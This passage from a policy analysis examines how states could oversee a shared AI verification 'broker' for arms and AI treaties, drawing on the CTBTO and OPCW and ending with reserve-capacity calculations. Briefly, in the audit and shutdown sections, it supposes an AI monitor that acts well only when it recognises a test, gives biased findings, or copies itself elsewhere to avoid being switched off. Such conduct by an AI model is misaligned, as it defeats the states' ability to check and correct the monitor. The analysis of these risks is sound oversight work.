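*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets harsh terms for leaving. It would ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which the book warns would cause human extinction. An international agency would monitor computer chips. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, under the agency's supervision, surrender or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military attack if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

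This cost doesn't depend on states' own verification atrophying. The draft treats members' own information gathering as a key source for the agency, requires them to use their national technical means, and forbids them to interfere with one another's. It also partly separates the agreement from the agency's monitoring methods. The agency's staff could change those methods, for example to replace a faulty algorithm, with the approval of a majority of its 15-member Executive Council. Replacing the agency would probably require an amendment that every member accepted, so one state that was satisfied with the agency could block the change.

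Another provision could help members change monitors. If the agency decides it cannot adequately verify what chips are doing, their owners must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm they stay off. It is much easier to confirm that a data centre is idle than to work out what it is computing. Members could use the same rule while they tested a new monitor, although they could not use the chips in the meantime. There is no equivalent for nuclear missiles, which remain dangerous while monitoring is suspended.

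The proposal by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is also meant to preserve states' own verification. The parties must be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction, and the agreement would specifically support independent verification by the United States and China, which would also be the first members of its governing council. This would probably reassure those two countries, but smaller members would have less influence over the monitoring and less evidence of their own.

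Rivals might also be able to commit themselves without relying on a costly exit. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents designed to follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. If each government knew that its rival's important work depended on such agents, it would have less reason to fear secret cheating. But somebody would have to verify which agents the rival was using, and a state that lawfully withdrew from the treaty could presumably replace its agents.

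### Shutting the broker down or cutting its funds

Members of an AI broker could agree on a procedure for switching it off. This would avoid one of the worst effects of leaving alone, which is that the other members keep receiving findings about the state that left while it receives none. It would be difficult to choose who decides. If any member could stop the system, a state that planned to cheat could stop it first, and if every member had to agree, the state that the broker favoured could refuse. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft lets two-thirds of the Executive Council recall the agency's head, so with all 15 members voting, six could keep a bad one in office. Majority voting would not work in an agreement between two rivals, because neither could outvote the other.

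Members would need their own analysts to judge when to switch the system off, even though they could switch it off without them. A state that had kept its own ability to verify could press for a shutdown to gain an advantage, and members without independent evidence could not tell whether its complaint about the system was genuine.

Control of money has a similar weakness. Helfer recounts that when the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s, the loss of its funding put pressure on the other members to change their behaviour. The pressure would have been the same if the American complaints had been unfounded. Cutting a monitor's budget may also simply make the monitor worse. Fixed contributions, which the draft treaty would base on the UN's scale, make it harder for one rich state to buy favourable findings, but also harder for a wronged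 state to object.

Control of hardware works faster. If members jointly guard the data centres that run the system, they can physically disconnect it even if its operators object. A state also gains this power just by hosting the machines, and could use it against the other members. Splitting the system between several countries would reduce that danger if no part could run alone and the AI had not copied itself elsewhere. None of these controls would help members discover that the AI's findings were false.

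### Audits that a weak state could still run

An audit can partly make up for lost verification capacity, because a government knows where its own launchers are even if it can no longer find anyone else's. It could give a neutral auditor the true positions of some launchers in a sealed file, hide those launchers, and see whether the monitor finds them. If the monitor misses one launcher in ten, a test with 20 would have an 88 percent chance of exposing at least one miss. The agreement would have to permit such tests, or the state might be accused of a real violation.

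However, a monitor could pass every test and still be biased. It might find all of one state's hidden launchers but ignore its rival's. Only the rival knows where its own launchers are, and it has no reason to expose a mistake that benefits it. Neutral auditors could test the monitor in both countries, but they would need access to sites and enough skill to make the concealment realistic. They would also have to keep the AI from recognising the tests, since a system with aims of its own might behave well only when tested.

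Members could also ask auditors to examine the software, training data and records of how the monitor reached its findings. This might reveal tampering or a careless update without anyone visiting a missile base. But if the auditors used tools supplied by the monitor's operators, or a copy of the same AI, they could easily miss these problems. Governments that had dismissed their own specialists would have trouble judging whether the auditors were competent.

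### Appealing to judges and refusing to act

A right of appeal would help most when the broker accused a state of something specific. Judges could require the broker to produce evidence that people could examine, and reject any finding that lacked it. The accused state would then not have to prove that it had no hidden launchers, which might be impossible. It could also invite inspectors to the site. The draft treaty instead sends disputes to the Executive Council, whose member governments may vote according to their alliances.

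Judges would be much less useful when the broker missed a violation, because they would have no accusation to review. A state that suspected its rival would have to bring evidence, and without satellites or informants it might have none. Judges could also check whether a settlement followed the agreed rules, but, like governments, they could hardly tell whether a fairer bargain had been available.

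States could also refuse to act on a finding. Under the draft treaty, governments rather than the agency would carry out sanctions and attacks, so a false finding need not lead to either. Suppose acting on a true accusation is worth $4 billion to a state and acting on a false one costs it $6 billion. The state should act only if it thinks the accusation is more than 60 percent likely to be true. If it knows only that 70 percent of the broker's accusations are true, it should act on all of them, including the false ones. If only 50 percent were true, it should ignore them all.

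Refusing to act on the monitor's reports is therefore a crude protection for states that can't check them, and it doesn't protect against a report that wrongly clears a rival. Repeated refusals would also weaken the agreement, because a state that expected its neighbours to ignore the monitor would have less reason to fear being caught.

### Whether exit matters less than these controls

Treaty practice gives some reason to pay less attention to exit. Helfer reports a count of 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, of which only 191 had lost even one member through withdrawal. He stresses that withdrawal clauses are one of several ways to adjust a treaty, along with amendments, temporary exemptions and renegotiation. The members of most treaties evidently manage without leaving, though the count doesn't measure how often a threat to leave helped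 them get their way.

Unlike exit, joint controls can also correct the broker for every member. When a capable state leaves, the remaining members may be worse off, as the American departure from Open Skies showed. A successful audit or appeal would protect weak members as well as strong ones while leaving the agreement in place.

But a state needs others' cooperation to use the joint controls. It needs votes to change the operators, and judges or auditors who will take its complaint seriously. If the broker favours a majority of its members, they may block all of these remedies. Some ability to leave is then the only protection the state can use alone, and it may also persuade the majority to let the other controls work.

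A state's own verification capacity can help it strengthen the joint controls as well as leave the shared monitor. Even a state that could never realistically withdraw could use a small team of analysts to show auditors where to look.

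## Keeping enough capacity to leave

Even a small team of analysts needs evidence to examine and regular practice in examining it. The organisations that run the treaties on nuclear tests and chemical weapons give national specialists both, and their experience is the main reason to think that a shared system need not weaken national skills.

### National centres under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have yet to do so, but its monitoring network already operates. The stations record tremors in the ground and sound in the sea and air, and test the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, 293 of the planned 321 stations met the organisation's standards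 by the end of 2025.

The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there groups signals that seem to come from the same event, and analysts review the results and issue a bulletin. The centre gives member states the raw recordings as well as the bulletin. Chaari (2025) explains in *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* that the states make the final judgement about any event. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* therefore encourages each member to set up a national data centre, usually in an institute that already studies earthquakes or radiation.

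The raw recordings matter because the bulletin is an interpretation. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) warns that automatic processing can combine unrelated signals from distant stations into an event that never happened. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes the official bulletin as one of many that analysts could produce from the same data, and as limited by the supply of analysts. After the Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, analysts had too many signals to review. In 2025 a working group of member states approved a machine-learning program to prepare the draft that analysts review, so the network already partly resembles a shared AI monitor.

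Members' own findings can also differ from the shared one. US undersecretary Thomas DiNanno claimed that China conducted a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, but the CTBTO reported no seismic event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. Specialists with the raw recordings can search them again with more sensitive methods, such as comparing them with signals from earlier events. Members that received only the data centre's bulletin could not do this and would have to decide whom to believe.

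It is unclear how many members could do this. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that 153 of the 187 signatories had access to the data, with around 2,000 authorised users, and that some of these states made little use of it. States with access still need people to interpret the recordings. In 2025, 25 national centres tested new software for analysts and gave the CTBTO useful comments. The number of states that can analyse the data for themselves therefore probably lies between 25 and 153.

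Belgium is one of them. NDC.be's *Summary of activities in 2023* reports that the Belgian centre identified six samples with unusual amounts or mixtures of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release. The centre concluded that civilian sources were the most likely explanation. SCK CEN's *Belgian National Data Centre for the CTBT* adds that the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg centres agreed in 2019 to pool their expertise. Such an agreement could also reduce free-riding, since each government would know what the others had promised.

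The CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 national staff and station operators since 1999, including about 560 people in 2025. Since 2022 it has also helped 17 states to establish or re-establish their centres, and supplied 19 with equipment. These figures don't measure how well the recipients can analyse an event. The CTBTO is still developing measures of that, and is checking how much the new centres use the data. Some centres had to be re-established because they had stopped functioning, even though the recordings were available to them.

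National centres can test themselves on invented treaty violations in preparedness exercises, which Rizzo, Ross and Gestermann (2023), in *NPE*, describe as an independent assessment of performance. A government would need similar tests every year to measure how fast its own capacity was decaying.

The test-ban network is strong evidence that shared monitoring need not erode states' own skills. It has helped many states build skills they lacked, and the leading states have continued to develop their own. The United States, for example, gave the CTBTO analysis software that it was developing for its own national centre. But the CTBTO works deliberately to build members' skills, holding about 30 training events a year. Its members have frozen its budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, so training will have to compete for money with replacing ageing stations.

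The comparison also makes an AI broker look better than it should in some ways. Earthquake institutes would keep many of their analysts even without a treaty, whereas few civilian institutes need people who can recognise a missile launcher. Some national centres analyse radioactive samples with the same software as the International Data Centre, so they could repeat its errors. A state that lost access to the network would keep its analysts but lose many of the recordings they use, although it could still draw on its own stations and other seismic networks.

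### Laboratories that have to keep passing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends samples from suspected chemical attacks to national laboratories that have proved their competence. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries. To stay in good standing, a laboratory normally has to take a proficiency test at least once a year, and its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B.

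Each participant receives two sets of material, according to slides published by AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency. Each set contains a sample, a control, and a blank made of the same background material, such as soil or water. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at the British laboratory says that staff have 15 days from opening the first sample to report their results, and work long hours and weekends to finish. When the British laboratory helped to prepare a test, it spent months checking the quality of the samples.

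Failures are uncommon. Seven of the 89 ratings that laboratories now on the list received in the six tests from 2023 to 2025 were a C or D. These ratings probably understate how often laboratories fail, because the list leaves out those that have lost their designation. As of March 2026, the OPCW had temporarily suspended four of the 29 laboratories. Exactly four of the 29 had ratings that fell short of the rule, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The list in OPCW (2023) had one suspension among 26 laboratories, and the list in OPCW (2024) had one among 30.

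A suspended laboratory may do other work for the OPCW but receives no real samples from it. Recovery may also take a long time. The Indian and Japanese laboratories each received a C in the second test of 2024, then another C and a B. To meet the rule again, each would need As in its next two tests. By then, at two tests a year, each would have spent about two years below the standard.

The tests can therefore reveal a decline before a real investigation depends on the laboratory. They also give governments a reason to keep funding the laboratories, because the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* presents designation as a mark of quality. But many of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, which need them to protect their own troops, so the tests are probably not the only reason they stay open. A laboratory that works through the weekend for a test may also do better than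 on an ordinary day.

### Inspectors who have never carried out an inspection

Members of the test-ban treaty can't request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, but the CTBTO already keeps a roster of about 240 stand-in inspectors, including trainees. In late 2025 it listed everyone on the roster as due for a refresher until they passed two timed online tests. It also let small groups practise with the equipment in Austria and sent experts to a cave area in Slovakia to try out seismic and electrical methods.

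Full-scale mock inspections are much rarer. The CTBTO held them in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned another for 2025 in Sri Lanka, which withdrew as host that February, and the CTBTO rescheduled it for 2026 in Namibia. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported that organisers expected to transport around 150 tonnes of equipment. An inspector who joined the roster in 2015 could have waited more than a decade for an exercise of this size.

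Smaller exercises can still expose serious weaknesses. A 2024 exercise in Hungary produced lessons about logistics, communications and safety, which the CTBTO has been working through since. But, as with New START, inspectors cannot learn from mock inspections how a hostile host would behave. An online test reveals even less, because someone can pass it without being able to find anything in the field.

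### Copies of the raw data

An AI broker could give every member a copy of the evidence behind its findings. Storing it need not cost much. The CTBTO distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products a year, which would fit on one large hard drive. Satellite images would take up more space, but the main expense would be employing analysts who could use the evidence.

Secrecy would be a much greater obstacle than it is for the CTBTO. Its recordings of distant tremors reveal few state secrets, but a broker might hold pictures from inside missile bases or records of what a data centre had computed. States might have supplied this material only because the broker promised not to show it to a rival. Armed forces and AI companies would strongly resist making copies, and the broker's operators might also object, since members could use the copies to expose mistakes.

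Members could start by copying only the less sensitive evidence, such as declarations and commercial satellite images. Each could hold the rest in encrypted form, with a neutral court keeping the key and releasing it under rules agreed in advance. If a rival held the key instead, it could refuse to release it just when a departing state needed the data. Even with a neutral court, the rival might fear that somebody would steal the key or eventually break the encryption.

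*Verification for International AI Governance* discusses another option, a neutral data centre whose equipment all sides would check. Members could run their own analysis software there on a rival's confidential data and take away only a narrow answer, such as whether a count exceeded a limit. Their specialists could then practise on real evidence without being able to copy it. A state would still need a guarantee that it could use the centre after leaving the broker.

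Such access would be especially valuable for agreements about AI. The same report finds that states have little reliable knowledge of each other's computing, which limits what they can check alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three depend on features built into chips or on devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these three with relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A state that left a broker might have to rely mostly on its own intelligence and any whistleblowers it could reach.

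The copies would become a formality if nobody opened them, or if only the broker's software could read them. To prevent this, the agreement could require each member to answer a few questions every year using its own copy and software.

### Blind comparisons

A member's analysts and the broker could also examine the same sites separately and submit their findings before seeing each other's. Some cases should have known answers, because a disagreement otherwise shows only that at least one side is wrong. Others should contain no violation, so that a team can't score well by reporting one every time. The OPCW sends out blank samples for the same reason.

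If an analyst needed half a day per site, comparing 100 sites would take 50 working days each quarter, or most of one analyst's time. Preparing realistic cases would probably cost more, as it does for the OPCW. The broker's operators might resist a test that could embarrass them. Intelligence services would have a better reason to object, because an analyst who spotted a well-hidden launcher would reveal how much the service could see. A neutral examiner could reduce that risk by keeping individual answers secret.

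The comparison would be almost worthless if the cases were easy or if the analysts used the broker's own model. The OPCW can reasonably stop sending samples to a laboratory that fails a test, but if a state that failed the comparison lost its right to challenge the broker, the weakest members would lose protection when they most needed it. It would be better for the examiner to report the failure to the legislature that sets the state's verification budget.

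### Rehearsing life without the broker

For four weeks a year, a member could stop reading the broker's findings and write its own report on whether its rivals were complying. The broker would continue monitoring, and a neutral official would hold its findings and pass on only urgent warnings. The member could then compare its report with the broker's findings.

A rehearsal would test what a blind comparison leaves out, such as whether officials could buy satellite images quickly or reach the right people in allied governments. Health officials in the Western Pacific have run a similar drill almost every year since 2008. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* reports that organisers of the first drill could reach only 19 of the region's 27 national contact points by email. From 2011 they could reach more than 95 percent. The drills may not account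 for the whole improvement, but they exposed a basic problem that countries could fix before an emergency.

A team of 40 would spend 160 person-weeks on a four-week rehearsal, much of it repeating work that the broker had already done. Finance ministries would object, and so might the analysts, much as some Pentagon staff resisted giving up Claude. Rivals might also suspect that a state rehearsing alone was preparing to leave. If the agreement required every member to rehearse, rivals could infer nothing about a state's intentions from its rehearsal.

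If teams knew the dates in advance, they could save up the broker's findings and rely on them throughout the rehearsal. Four weeks is also too short for most reference data to become outdated. The dates should therefore vary, and an occasional rehearsal should last several months. That would be harder to arrange, and judging by the twelve years between the CTBTO's full-scale exercises, governments would be tempted to keep postponing it.

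### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause would end the broker's mandate on a fixed date unless the members renewed it. Supporters would have to win a vote to keep the broker, instead of critics having to win one to remove it. The clause should cover only the broker, so that the limits on weapons or AI stay in force if its mandate ends.

Renewal would take up diplomats' time and could leave a gap in monitoring if the talks failed. It would also let any member whose vote was essential demand something in return. The operators and any state that benefited from the broker's mistakes would probably oppose the clause. Running the old broker alongside a replacement for a year would reduce the risk of a gap, but the members would have to pay for both.

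A vote to renew would mean little if most members could not manage without the broker, because they would have to vote yes whatever they thought of it. Each member should therefore complete a rehearsal shortly before the vote, so that its government knows whether it could realistically refuse.

### How much capacity to keep

Reserve capacity is the part of its national verification capacity that a state maintains although the shared monitor does the routine work. The exit-cost formula shows how much a state needs, once its government has decided how high an exit cost it will accept. Suppose the ceiling is $4 billion, so that the state can credibly threaten to leave over any harm greater than that. With the earlier invented values, in billions of dollars, it needs

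1 + (1 − K)(1 + 5 × 1.5) ≤ 4

8.5 × (1 − K) ≤ 3

K ≥ 1 − 3 ÷ 8.5, or about 65 percent.

Now suppose that copies of the raw data and regular drills halve the full rebuild time, from five years to two and a half. The state then needs

1 + (1 − K)(1 + 2.5 × 1.5) ≤ 4

4.75 × (1 − K) ≤ 3

K ≥ 1 − 3 ÷ 4.75, or about 37 percent.

If full capacity costs $200 million a year and the cost falls in proportion to capacity, the larger reserve costs about $130 million a year and the smaller one about $74 million. The data and drills are worth paying for if they cost less than the difference, about $56 million a year. But nobody has measured how much time the data and drills would save. If they cut the rebuild time by only a quarter, the state would need to keep about 55 percent of its capacity.

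The result is also sensitive to the other values. In the table, each row changes one assumption and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption changed | Reserve needed | Reserve needed if rebuilding takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 37% |
| Poor sight costs $0.3bn a year | 0% | 0% |
| Poor sight costs $3bn a year | 81% | 65% |
| Lost cooperation costs $2bn | 76% | 58% |
| A full rebuild takes 3 years | 45% | 8% |
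| A full rebuild takes 8 years | 77% | 57% |
| Sight improves steadily during the rebuild | 23% | 0% |
| The ceiling is $6bn | 41% | 0% |

The result depends most on the cost of poor visibility, which is one of the hardest values to estimate. If lost cooperation alone cost more than $4 billion, no reserve would be large enough, and the state would have to rely on audits, appeals and other joint controls.

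A state should also apply the percentage separately to each capability it needs to reach a finding, since satellites are of little use without analysts. In a small programme, the percentage leaves too few people, since 37 percent of a four-person team is about one and a half. Governments with small programmes would do better to share a full team, as the Benelux countries have begun to do.

The calculation can also help set the date in a sunset clause. In the earlier model of decay, a state that pays for half the necessary upkeep falls to 65 percent of its capacity after about seven and a half years. A vote after five years would come while its exit cost was still below $4 billion, but one after ten years would be too late. If raw data and drills halved the rebuild time, the same upkeep would be enough indefinitely, because the state's capacity would never fall below 50 percent.
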